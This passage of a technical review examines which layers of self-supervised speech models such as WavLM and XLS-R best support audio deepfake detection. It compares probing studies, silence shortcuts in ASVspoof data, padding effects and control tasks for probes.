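Mallat and colleagues compared each layer with 17 acoustic properties of the recordings to find out what the layers represent. Three of these properties describe voice quality. Jitter is how much successive vocal fold cycles vary in length, shimmer is how much they vary in loudness, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular tone in the voice with the noise. The other fourteen include pitch, energy, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) and the spectral centroid (the average frequency weighted by energy, which listeners hear as brightness).

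Their method starts from canonical correlation analysis, which Pasad and colleagues also used. One set of measurements is a layer's pooled vector *x*, the other is the list of acoustic properties *y*, and the analysis first finds the two weighted combinations, one from each set, that correlate most strongly across the recordings:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,s} \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{xy}\, s}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{xx}\, w}\;\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma_{yy}\, s}}$$

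Here *w* and *s* are the two sets of weights, Σ<sub>xy</sub> holds the covariances between the layer's values and the properties, and Σ<sub>xx</sub> and Σ<sub>yy</sub> hold the covariances within each side. The analysis then finds a second pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has used every dimension of the smaller side. The resulting correlations are ρ<sub>1</sub> ≥ ρ<sub>2</sub> ≥ …, each between 0 and 1. Stretching or rotating the layer's vectors does not change these correlations, so layers with different scales can be compared.

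To get one number per layer, researchers used to average the correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) objected, in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, that a plain average treats every direction as equally important, although many directions in a network are mostly noise. They weight each correlation by how much of the layer its direction accounts for:

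$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|$$

The vector *h<sub>i</sub>* lists the values of the *i*-th combination over all recordings, and *z<sub>j</sub>* lists those of the layer's *j*-th number. If two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first has four times the weight of the second, the plain average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.74.

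Mallat and colleagues first reduced each layer's 1,536 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the recordings differ most. Canonical correlation needs many more recordings than dimensions, or it will find strong correlations in noise.

Fourteen of the 17 properties had their highest value at layer 7. The spectral centroid rose from 0.66 at layer 0 to 0.96, then fell to 0.63 at layer 12. Mean pitch peaked at 0.88 and the formants at 0.76 to 0.78. The three voice-quality measures kept rising to the last layer: jitter from 0.52 to 0.89, shimmer from 0.53 to 0.90 and the harmonics-to-noise ratio from 0.55 to 0.94. Mallat and colleagues conclude that the late layers detect fakes better because they are more sensitive to voice quality, which vocoders tend to distort. They attribute the slightly worse result at layer 12 to a loss of spectral information.

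These values look unreliable for two reasons. First, ten of the fourteen properties that peak at layer 7 rise by exactly 0.04 at every step from layer 2 to layer 5, and the other four rise by exactly 0.03. Separate measurements of pitch, loudness and timbre are unlikely to rise so uniformly. Second, Mallat and colleagues say that each value is the squared correlation between one property and the layer's first combination. If a single combination has a value of 0.96 with brightness and 0.88 with mean pitch, then brightness and pitch must correlate at 0.85 or more across the recordings. That is hard to believe of volunteers' recordings, because the microphone affects brightness but not pitch. They may have run the analysis once per property, but then each run would give only one correlation and the weighting would have no effect.

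Elabid and Arar found a different pattern in the same model. They trained linear probes to predict pitch and the harmonics-to-noise ratio from the mean of each layer, using 5,000 recordings from ASVspoof 2019 and testing on speakers the probes had not seen. Probes on layer 1 did best, explaining 91% of the variation in both measures. Probes on layer 12 explained 76% for pitch and 72% for the harmonics-to-noise ratio, whereas Mallat and colleagues' analysis found the harmonics-to-noise ratio strongest at layer 12. Like Elabid and Arar, Chiu and colleagues found that pitch is easiest to predict from the very first layers.

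The reduction to 50 dimensions could account for part of the conflict. A layer may fully encode a property along directions in which recordings differ little, and principal component analysis discards those directions. A value that rises with depth would then mean that the property has moved into the directions in which recordings differ most, not that deeper layers contain more information about it.

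### Why a correlation does not show what the probe uses

Even if the correlation values were sound, they would not show whether the probe uses voice quality to detect fakes. A layer could output two numbers, one that follows the harmonics-to-noise ratio and one that separates fake voices from real ones for some other reason. The canonical correlation would be high because of the first number, while the probe would put all its weight on the second.

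Mallat and colleagues also mixed real and spoofed speech in the analysis, which makes the correlations harder to interpret. If vocoders lower jitter, any direction that separates fake from real voices will correlate with jitter, even if it follows some other trace of synthesis. Computing the correlations within real speech alone would remove this effect.

The remaining evidence is that two curves over thirteen layers both improve with depth, but many things change steadily with depth. In Elabid and Arar's study, the acoustic properties they tested were easiest to predict from layer 1, while layers 3 to 5 detected spoofing best. They conclude that probes for these properties do not explain the ranking of the layers.

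Mallat and colleagues also mapped the layers with t-SNE, which arranges vectors on a plane so that similar ones end up close together. At layer 6 each attack formed its own cluster. At layer 11 the attacks lay along a horseshoe with the real recordings at one end, which they interpret as a scale of vocal naturalness. The horseshoe suggests that one continuous quantity dominates the layer, but it doesn't show which quantity that is.

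### Choosing layers for unfamiliar recordings

Serrano and colleagues also trained on ASVspoof 5, but they looked for layers that work well on recordings from other sources. For each layer of six frozen models, they projected each frame to 128 numbers, averaged over time and added a linear classifier, which is equivalent to a linear probe on the mean. They tested on the ASVspoof 5 test set and three outside collections, which were a set of real and synthetic speech in seven languages other than English, In-the-Wild, and LlamaPartialSpoof, which imitates a disinformation campaign.

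For every model and test set, the error started high, dropped steeply towards the intermediate layers and rose again towards the output. Serrano and colleagues picked one layer per model by hand after looking at the test errors. They chose layer 4 of 12 for WavLM Base, layer 6 of 24 for XLS-R, layer 8 of 24 for WavLM Large and layer 9 of 48 for MMS.

| | In-the-Wild | Seven languages | ASVspoof 5 test | LlamaPartialSpoof |
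|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base, layer 4 | 17.8% | 29.0% | 9.5% | 31.7% |
| XLS-R, layer 6 | 5.6% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 15.8% |

With WavLM Base, the best single layer had an average error of 22.0% over these four sets, and a back end with learned weights for all layers reduced that to 15.2%. With WavLM Large, the single layer did better, at 11.0% against 13.5%.

In *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026), Mallat, Panariello and colleagues at EURECOM again chose a layer of WavLM Base, this time as the starting point for analyzing attention heads. They used only the mean for pooling, cut the recordings to four seconds and kept the layer with the lowest development error. This was layer 7 for WavLM Base, with an error of 5.4%, and layer 5 for wav2vec 2.0 Base, with 6.4%.

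### Decision trees and zones of depth

Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, used a more flexible probe. They pooled each layer into its mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum, then trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees (here 200), on these values. They trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA and tested on its test set and five outside ones. They scored each layer by balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on real voices and its accuracy on fakes, where chance is 50%.

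In XLS-R, layer 19 scored highest at 79.0%, followed by layers 6 (77.7%), 17 (76.5%) and 7 (76.4%). Beheshti and colleagues stopped at these four, although layer 11 was only 0.2 points below layer 7. The top four were layers 7 to 10 in WavLM Large and layers 14, 17, 20 and 21 in XLSR-53, an older model with the same architecture and training objective as XLS-R. XLSR-53 was trained on 56,000 hours of speech and XLS-R on 436,000, so a best layer found in one model may not carry over even to a closely related one.

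They then built a detector on the four chosen layers of XLS-R. Its average EER on the five outside test sets was 4.59% with one random seed and 4.81% over three seeds. Seven variants that swapped or added layers at similar depths averaged between 4.69% and 5.15%, which is within the variation they expect from the seed. A detector on only layers 6 and 19 reached 4.53%. A detector on layers 1 to 4 averaged 12.55%, and one on layers 21 to 24 averaged 8.74%.

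Beheshti and colleagues conclude that the exact layer matters little as long as it comes from one of two zones, one in the middle of the network and the other late. These zones have no sharp borders. Layers 13 to 16, which lie between them, averaged 5.89%, about the same as layers 4 to 7 (5.88%), which include two of the four chosen layers.

On ASVspoof 5, their detector had an EER of 0.86% on the development set and 11.03% on the test set. They attribute the gap to the adversarial filters because, they write, the two sets contain the same attacks. But the test set has new attacks and much compressed audio, and either could explain part of the gap.

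### The best layers compared

| Study | Model | Training data | Pooling | Probe | Best layer, and how chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallat and colleagues, layers | WavLM Base | ASVspoof 5 | Mean and standard deviation | Linear | 11, lowest error on development and test sets |
| Mallat and colleagues, heads | WavLM Base | ASVspoof 5 | Mean | Linear | 7, on the development set |
| Serrano and colleagues | WavLM Base | ASVspoof 5 | Mean | Linear | 4, by hand on four test sets |
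| Elabid and Arar | WavLM Base | ASVspoof 2019 LA | Mean, with and without standard deviation | Two-layer network | 3 on the development set, 5 on the test set, 4 on In-the-Wild |
| Serrano and colleagues | XLS-R | ASVspoof 5 | Mean | Linear | 6, by hand on four test sets |
| Beheshti and colleagues | XLS-R | ASVspoof 2019 LA | Mean, standard deviation, maximum, minimum | XGBoost | 19, 6, 17, 7, by balanced accuracy on six test sets |
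| Xiao and Vu | XLS-R | ASVspoof 2019 LA | Attention | One classifier per layer, trained together | 4–8 and 18–21, by learned weight |

The training data do not explain why Mallat and colleagues found layer 11 of WavLM Base best while Serrano and colleagues chose layer 4, since both trained on ASVspoof 5. Elabid and Arar trained on ASVspoof 2019, and layer 4 was also their best on In-the-Wild, with an EER of 18.3% compared with Serrano and colleagues' 17.8%. The test data can't be the whole explanation either, because on the ASVspoof 5 test set, Serrano and colleagues found that errors rise towards the output, while Mallat and colleagues found that they fall until layer 11.

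Pooling is the best candidate explanation for that difference. EURECOM's two studies use the same model, training set and kind of probe. When the team dropped the standard deviation from the pooling, the best layer moved from 11 to 7 and the development error rose from 3.33% to 5.4%. Serrano and colleagues left it out too. The standard deviation measures how much each of a layer's values varies over the recording, which a classifier can't recover from the mean. Much of a late layer's evidence could be in that variation.

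However, Elabid and Arar tested both pooling methods on every layer and found almost no difference between them, with the same best layers each time. They used recordings from ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild and a small network as the classifier, so the standard deviation may still matter for a linear probe on ASVspoof 5. EURECOM's second study also had a four-second limit, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the pooling.

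The type of probe seems to matter less than how researchers score it. Beheshti and colleagues chose decision trees because logistic regression performed near chance on the outside datasets. Yet Xiao and Vu list a logistic regression on frozen XLS-R with an EER of 21.3% on In-the-Wild, and one on the two-billion-parameter version with 7.2%. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold set on the training data, while the EER uses a new threshold for each test set, so a probe whose scores shift between datasets can have poor balanced accuracy and still have a good EER. When Beheshti and colleagues ranked the layers of XLS-R by EER, the top four changed from 6, 7, 17 and 19 to 7 through 10. Layers 17 and 19 may therefore have ranked high because their thresholds carry over well to other datasets.

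Earlier work had already linked the ranking of layers to the classifier. *Representation Selective Self-distillation* (2022) used layer 5 of XLSR-53, far below the best range of layers that Beheshti and colleagues found in that model, and reported that the error varied with both the layer and the back-end classifier. In *Exploring Green AI for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024), layer 2 of wav2vec 2.0 had the lowest average error across six kinds of classifier.

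Much of the remaining disagreement arises because researchers choose the best layer using different recordings. Serrano and colleagues and EURECOM's second study both trained a linear probe on mean WavLM Base features using ASVspoof 5. One chose layer 4 for its results on outside recordings, and the other chose layer 7 for its development error. These choices are compatible, since layer 4 had a development error of 6.9% and layer 7 had 5.4%. The same effect appears within a single experiment by Elabid and Arar, where layer 3 did best on the development set, layer 5 on the test set and layer 4 on In-the-Wild. Choosing layer 3 based on the development set would have given an EER of 21.0% on In-the-Wild, compared with 18.3% for layer 4.

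The ASVspoof 2019 development set is an especially poor guide to the best layer because it has the same six attacks as the training set. Layer 3 had the lowest EER there, 0.43%, which means it misclassified about 11 of the 2,548 real recordings. In Beheshti and colleagues' experiments, a detector using layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 had an EER of 0.39% on this set but averaged 25.28% on the outside datasets.

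Picking the layer on the test sets avoids this problem but makes the reported errors too optimistic, since a user would not have the answers in advance. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their choice an "oracle". Beheshti and colleagues ranked layers on the same outside datasets they later used to report their detector's errors, and they checked the ranking by leaving out one dataset at a time. Layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four in all six cases, layer 17 in four, and layer 7 in only two.

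## Silence in the recordings and its effect on layer rankings

Several of these layer rankings come from probes trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, where real recordings have longer silences at both ends than fakes. A layer can therefore rank high because a probe can easily detect silence from it. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it separates real from fake recordings in one dataset but is not a trace of speech synthesis.

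Elabid and Arar measured the silence at the start of each test-set recording. They counted frames as silent until one came within 40 dB of the loudest frame, or at least a ten-thousandth of its power. The median real recording starts with 0.77 seconds of silence and the median fake with 0.05 seconds.

### Where the gap comes from

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) traces the gap to how developers prepare training recordings for text-to-speech systems. They usually trim the silence, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished system starts talking at once. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds that these systems work from text, which doesn't mark the silence before the first word. Voice converters start from a human recording and keep its silence.

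Zhang and colleagues counted the silent frames in each recording, including pauses between words. On average, about 40% of the frames in real speech are silent. The share is similar in voice conversion and clearly lower in most text-to-speech attacks, although A02 is an exception. In another dataset, a text-to-speech system based on Tacotron 2 produced about as much silence as the real speakers, so the gap depends on how people prepared the recordings.

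The length of a silence and its content are different cues. Müller and colleagues point out that silence in a real recording contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may fail to imitate. A detector that picked up on this failure would be using a legitimate sign of synthesis. Length is a poor sign because anyone can add half a second of silence to a fake. Trimming removes both cues, so the rise in error after trimming is an upper estimate of how much length alone contributes to detectors' accuracy.

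### How much detectors depended on it

Müller and colleagues trained a small network using only the duration of each recording's opening silence. Its EER was 15.1% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set and 31.1% on the development set, because fewer of the attacks in the development set have short silences. They then trained three ordinary detectors with and without the silence at the ends of the recordings. The detectors' EERs were between 5.9% and 8.3% with the silence and rose to 26% to 27% without it, worse than the small network's 15.1%.

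They also trained one of these detectors, a recurrent network, on untrimmed audio and trimmed only the test recordings, which raised its EER from 7.35% to 35.32%. The EER of RawNet2, a stronger detector that works directly on the waveform, rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when they trimmed its training data. It is unclear whether they also trimmed the test data in that experiment. None of the four detectors contained a pretrained speech model.

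The organisers of the next challenge prepared test sets without silence at the ends and others without the pauses between words. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the silence at the ends carried more information than the pauses.

Elabid and Arar repeated the silence-only test with logistic regression, using the length of the silence at the start and end of each clip. The EER on the ASVspoof 2019 test set was 18.8% with the silence threshold set 30 dB below the loudest frame and 23.4% with it set 40 dB below. On In-the-Wild the same classifiers had EERs of 49.2% and 58.4%, which is chance or worse. Fakes in In-the-Wild have longer opening silences than real clips, with medians of 0.24 and 0.00 seconds, which reverses the pattern in ASVspoof 2019. A detector that has learned to associate silence with real speech will therefore be misled there.

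### Four combinations of training and test audio

To find out how much each layer depends on silence, Elabid and Arar trained their small classifier on every layer of frozen WavLM Base twice, once on the original recordings and once on recordings with the silence trimmed from both ends. They tested each version on both original and trimmed audio, with five random seeds. For layer 4, pooled into its mean and standard deviation, the EERs on ASVspoof 2019 were:

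| | Original test audio | Trimmed test audio |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original audio | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained on trimmed audio | 5.37% | 5.99% |

For the detector trained on original audio, trimming silence from the test recordings raises the error from 1.48% to 7.75%, a test effect of 6.27 percentage points. Trimming the training recordings too lowers the error to 5.99%, a training effect of −1.76 points. Removing silence from both sets therefore raises the error by 4.51 points in total.

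The detector trained on trimmed audio has only a slightly higher error when the test audio changes, 5.99% instead of 5.37%, which is a test effect of 0.62 points. The interaction is the difference between the two detectors' test effects, 0.62 − 6.27 = −5.65 points. Almost all of the increase in error occurs in the detector that had silence available in training, so that detector must have been relying on silence. If trimming only made recordings harder to judge, for example by shortening them, both detectors' errors would rise by about the same amount and the interaction would be close to zero.

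Every detector trained on original audio lost points when only the test audio was trimmed, from 6.3 at layer 4 to 19.9 at layer 1. The interaction was negative at all twelve layers with both kinds of pooling. Elabid and Arar computed confidence intervals by resampling speakers, and none included zero.

The error rates for individual attacks fit the explanation about how systems produce silence. When silence was trimmed in both training and testing, the EER for A10 rose from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%, depending on the layer and pooling. The EER for A11 also rose sharply. Both attacks use Tacotron 2, and Zhang and colleagues had found that these two were also the most affected in other detectors. The EERs for the three voice conversion attacks, A17 to A19, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and A17 became slightly easier to detect.

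The effect of trimming is less clear on In-the-Wild. Layer 4 had an error of 18.26% with original audio throughout, 17.63% with only the test audio trimmed, 16.93% with only the training audio trimmed and 15.08% with both trimmed. Removing the shortcut seems to help, but the test has only 54 speakers per class, and the interval for the total improvement of 3.18 points runs from a 6.5-point improvement to a 0.3-point increase in error. The evidence is stronger at layers 6, 8 and 9, where training on trimmed audio lowered the error by 2.5 to 5.4 points even on original test audio, with intervals that exclude zero.

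Trimming silence from only the test audio changed results on In-the-Wild by at most 1.1 points at any layer, probably because the real clips there have almost no silence to remove. For a detector that associates real speech with a long opening pause, that cue is missing from these clips with or without trimming.

### Whether the ranking holds

Elabid and Arar then ranked the twelve layers by error, once with original audio throughout and once with trimmed audio throughout, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of layers and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With *C* pairs in the same order, *D* pairs in reversed order and *n* layers,

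$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

so that 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relationship and −1 a complete reversal. Twelve layers make 66 pairs. On the ASVspoof 2019 test set tau was 0.58, which corresponds to 52 pairs in the same order and 14 reversed. On In-the-Wild it was 0.73 or 0.76, depending on the pooling, or nine and eight reversed pairs. The intervals are wide (0.42 to 0.85 for the 0.73), so the higher values on In-the-Wild don't establish that the ranking is more stable there.

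These are the errors on the ASVspoof 2019 test set with mean and standard deviation pooling:

| Layer | Original audio | Trimmed audio | Rank, original → trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.15% | 15.97% | 6 → 12 |
| 2 | 2.78% | 11.90% | 5 → 10 |
| 3 | 1.61% | 8.67% | 3 → 5 |
| 4 | 1.48% | 5.99% | 2 → 3 |
| 5 | 1.37% | 5.03% | 1 → 1 |
| 6 | 2.37% | 5.26% | 4 → 2 |
| 7 to 12 | 3.23–5.89% | 6.72–11.94% | Same order among themselves |

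Layers 1 and 2 account for 11 of the 14 reversed pairs, and tau for the other ten layers is 0.87. Both layers outperform all of layers 7 to 12 when the recordings include silence, but without silence layer 1 ranks last and layer 2 ranks third from last.

Elabid and Arar's linear probes predicted the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer, explaining 73% to 74% of its variation. This doesn't support the idea that the lowest layers represent silence best. It seems more likely that layers 1 and 2 hold less other evidence that a small classifier can use, so removing the silence leaves them with little.

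Silence in the recordings matters for the claim that lower layers are the most useful, because rankings based on untrimmed ASVspoof 2019 recordings probably overrate the first two layers of WavLM Base, and perhaps of similar models. Beheshti and colleagues trimmed the silence before training, and their detector on layers 1 to 4 of XLS-R was far worse than those on middle layers. The claim that layers 3 to 6 of WavLM Base work best still holds. With and without silence, layer 5 came first on the ASVspoof 2019 test set and layer 4 came first on In-the-Wild. Layers 7 to 12 also kept their order.

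### Stricter trimming

Trimming at 40 dB doesn't remove all the silence. If a click or breath just above the threshold comes before a pause, trimming stops at the click and the pause stays in. Elabid and Arar retrained the silence-only classifier on what remained after trimming, and it still reached an EER of 33% to 36% on ASVspoof 2019. So the 5.99% result for layer 4 may still depend partly on silence.

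They repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds, trimming the ends of each recording where the power was below 1% (20 dB) or about 3% (15 dB) of the loudest frame's. The rankings now agreed less, with tau falling to between 0.36 and 0.48 on ASVspoof 2019 and to between 0.48 and 0.64 on In-the-Wild. At 15 dB, the best layer on the ASVspoof test set moved from 5 to 6. At 20 dB it moved only with mean pooling; with standard deviations added, the two layers were practically tied at 5.80% and 5.82%. On In-the-Wild, layer 4 was still the best.

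These thresholds may also remove speech, because a soft consonant at the start of a word or a voice trailing off at the end of a sentence can easily be 15 or 20 dB quieter than the loudest vowel. At 15 dB, the procedure removed a median of 1.64 seconds from the real test recordings, which is 54% of their length, compared with 1.17 seconds at 40 dB. Elabid and Arar did not check whether the extra audio contained speech. They added the stricter thresholds after seeing the 40 dB results and present them as a sensitivity check.

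The shift from layer 5 to layer 6 could thus mean that the remaining silence had been helping layer 5, or that layer 6 works better on clipped words. Either way, the shift matters little in practice because the two layers are adjacent and differ little in error. The low rank of layers 1 and 2 matters more, and it already appears at 40 dB, where the risk of cutting speech is much smaller.

### Zero padding changes the features

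Trimming shortens recordings, which creates a problem for WavLM Base. Researchers usually process recordings in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros so that all have the same length. An attention mask, which marks the frames that contain audio, lets the transformer ignore these zeros. The convolutions before the transformer don't receive the mask, so they process the zeros along with the audio.

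The first convolutional layer of WavLM Base applies group normalisation to each of its 512 channels. It subtracts the channel's mean from every value and divides by the channel's standard deviation, both computed over the whole input, including any padding. If a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over two seconds of speech, adding two seconds of zeros lowers the variance to 0.5. The layer then divides by 0.71 instead of 1, so every value in the speech part becomes 1.41 times as large. The later layers are nonlinear, so their outputs don't simply scale by the same factor.

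Elabid and Arar measured how much padding changed each layer's output on 500 training recordings. They divided the average difference between the padded and unpadded outputs by the average size of the unpadded values. At layer 4 the ratio was 0.31 for original audio and 0.44 for trimmed audio, which needs more padding (a median of 1.76 seconds against 0.85). An attention mask reduced the ratios to 0.15 and 0.34.

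According to Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2* documentation, models with group normalisation, such as wav2vec 2.0 Base, were trained without an attention mask, and their inputs should be padded with zeros. Zero-padding makes the input resemble the pretraining input, but a recording's features still depend on how much padding it gets. Elabid and Arar avoided this problem by running each recording through the model separately, at its own length.

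Padding had little effect on detection. On ASVspoof 2019, it lowered layer 4's error from 1.48% to 1.23% for original audio and from 6.44% to 6.42% for trimmed audio. On In-the-Wild, it made detection slightly worse for original audio and slightly better for trimmed audio. The amount of padding is not much of a shortcut either, since a classifier given only that information had EERs of 42% to 49%. But when inputs are padded, trimming changes both the silence and the padding, so a researcher can't attribute the result to the silence alone. Elabid and Arar compared padded and unpadded inputs only for layer 4, so their results don't show whether padding would change the layer rankings.

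### Silence in XLS-R

Xiao and Vu had already looked at silence layer by layer in frozen XLS-R, using the detector that gives each layer its own classifier. A version that adds up the 25 scores without weights had these EERs:

| | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 0.33% | 16.83% |
| Without silence | 5.27% | 6.90% |

The direction is the same as in WavLM Base, but the gain on In-the-Wild is ten points, compared with about three for that model's layer 4. Xiao and Vu used a larger model and all its layers at once, and they added noise and reverberation in training. Their attention pooling would also let a detector give silent frames more weight than a plain mean does. Nobody has tested which of these differences accounts for the larger gain.

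Xiao and Vu also plotted, for every layer, how far the recordings lay from that layer's learned point for real speech. With silence in the training data, real and fake ASVspoof recordings lay further apart even in the deepest layers, which agrees with Elabid and Arar's finding that silence can be read from every layer. On In-the-Wild, more of the real recordings looked fake, especially in layers 1 to 3. Xiao and Vu suggest that the silences in In-the-Wild contain different noise and distortion. A simpler explanation, based on Elabid and Arar's measurements, is that at least half of the real clips have almost no opening silence.

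The trouble in layers 1 to 3 of XLS-R resembles the collapse of layers 1 and 2 in WavLM Base, and seeing a similar pattern in two models strengthens the result. But the experiments' designs are not equivalent. Xiao and Vu ran two of the four combinations of training and test audio, so they can't separate the training effect from the test effect. They also didn't publish each layer's error for both conditions, which is needed to compare the rankings.

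### Adding silence, and the newer training data

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and added four seconds of silence to test recordings. They used detectors built on XLS-R, most of them fine-tuned, and measured a weighted sum of the two error rates. When they put silence before the fakes, this sum rose by a factor of more than 60 for a fine-tuned detector on ASVspoof 2019. For a detector trained with random trimming, it rose by only about half. Rubio and colleagues conclude that trimming during training stops a detector from relying on the shortcut.

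The factor of 60 is large partly because the fine-tuned detector started at a cost of only 0.004. Its cost rose to about 0.26 with the added silence, while the cost of the detector trained with trimming rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. The silence affected the second detector much less, but that detector still performed no better than the first once the silence was added. The added silence is also almost as long as the detectors' 4.04-second input. If Rubio and colleagues padded the recordings before cutting them to that length, the detectors received hardly any speech, which would account for some of the increase in cost.

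The ASVspoof 5 test recordings have trimmed ends, but Rubio and colleagues found that silence still differs between real and fake speech in the training recordings. They also found that adding these recordings to the ASVspoof 2019 training data made silence a stronger cue. The WavLM Base probes that Mallat and colleagues and Serrano and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 5 could have learned to rely on silence, a cue they would lose on the test set, and this may hurt some layers more than others. Nobody has yet tested all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed training and test audio on ASVspoof 5, so the effect of silence on the choice between layers 4, 7 and 11 is unknown.

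## Control tasks, selectivity and what they can rule out

Silence is one reason a probe can separate real from fake recordings without detecting synthesis, and the probe's own ability to learn is another. Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so a flexible probe can learn a task that the speech model does not represent in any convenient form. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own learning. The paper studies text, and its method needs to be adapted for speech.

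### The argument

A probe's accuracy depends on the labels it is trained on as well as on the vectors. If the vectors preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them, whether or not the model ever represented the property in question. For example, a large network can learn to detect fakes from the waveform, but nobody would conclude that raw samples represent fakeness. High accuracy could therefore mean either that the vectors represent the property or that the probe worked it out from something else in them. To tell which, researchers need to know how well the same probe does on a task the model cannot have learned.

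Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the vector for one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. It can score well without using any grammar, by identifying the word and memorising its usual tag.

Their control task makes this the only way to succeed. They drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, a "word type", and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. "Walk" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, no amount of pretraining can have taught them to the model. Because they are consistent, a probe can still learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

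$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an older language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
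| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the random tags, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task, but dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not improve it.

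The flexible probe also tagged singular names ending in -s, such as the "Systems" in a company name, as plural in many cases. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined signs that a word was plural with signs that it was a name to form its own category.

Control tasks can also change a layer ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it. Rankings of speech model layers often rest on gaps just as small. In Elabid and Arar's experiment, the EERs of layers 4 and 5 of WavLM Base differed by 0.11 points.

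### What to randomise in speech

A spoofing probe receives one vector per recording, and recordings do not recur the way words do, so researchers have to choose something else to assign random labels to.

A control task could assign each recording a random label by coin flip. A test recording's label is then unrelated to anything the probe saw in training, so every probe scores at chance on the test set, and selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance. Only the training accuracy on the control task is informative, because it shows how many arbitrary labels the probe can store. A linear classifier on *d* numbers can usually fit random labels for about 2*d* examples. For the 1,536 numbers that Mallat and colleagues fed to each probe, that is about 3,000 recordings, far fewer than the 182,357 in the ASVspoof 5 training set. The decision trees that Beheshti and colleagues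 used have much more capacity. With 200 trees of up to 64 leaves each, they can hold up to 12,800 separate values, compared with 25,380 training recordings in ASVspoof 2019.

Another possible control assigns each speaker a random label. A probe that predicts these labels well on new recordings of the same speakers must be recognising their voices. This control is useful if some speakers appear only among the real recordings or only among the fakes, since a probe could then separate real from fake by recognising who is talking. Speaker identity helps the probe much less when every speaker appears in both classes.

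The attack is the closest counterpart to the word type. Every recording from attack A01 is fake, just as nearly every "the" is a determiner, so a probe could learn a separate signature for each of the eight training attacks without finding anything they share. To measure this, researchers could leave out the real speech, split the eight attacks at random into two groups of four, train the probe to tell the groups apart, and test it on new recordings of the same attacks. It would be wise to average over many of the 35 possible splits. With only eight attacks, compared with thousands of word types in a vocabulary, a single random split could put all the variants of one synthesiser in the same group, giving the groups a real acoustic difference.

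A probe would probably score high on a control task that assigns labels by attack. In their study of attention heads, Mallat and colleagues trained classifiers to name the attack from the output of a single head in layer 7 of WavLM Base. The classifiers chose among eight attacks and were right 76% to 82% of the time, depending on the head, compared with 12.5% by chance. If 64 numbers from one head are enough to identify the attack, a probe on the whole layer could probably learn almost any split of the attacks.

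### An example with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. Three layers of a speech model go through the same tests on equal numbers of real and fake recordings, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Layer P makes each attack easy to recognise but represents little that the attacks have in common. Layer Q represents a trace that all synthesisers leave. Layer R represents only the length of the opening silence. Nine in ten real recordings open with a long silence, compared with one in ten fakes.

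| | Layer P | Layer Q | Layer R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake, known attacks | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Random split of known attacks | 94% | 60% | 50% |
| Selectivity | 3 | 32 | 40 |
| Real or fake, unseen attacks | 58% | 88% | 90% |
| Real or fake, unseen attacks, silence trimmed | 58% | 87% | 50% |

Layer P has the highest accuracy of the three on known attacks. However, its selectivity of 3 suggests that the probe could be memorising signatures, and the drop to 58% on unseen attacks confirms this. Similarly, in Beheshti and colleagues' experiments, a detector on the outermost layers of XLS-R was nearly perfect on the attacks from its training set but poor on outside datasets.

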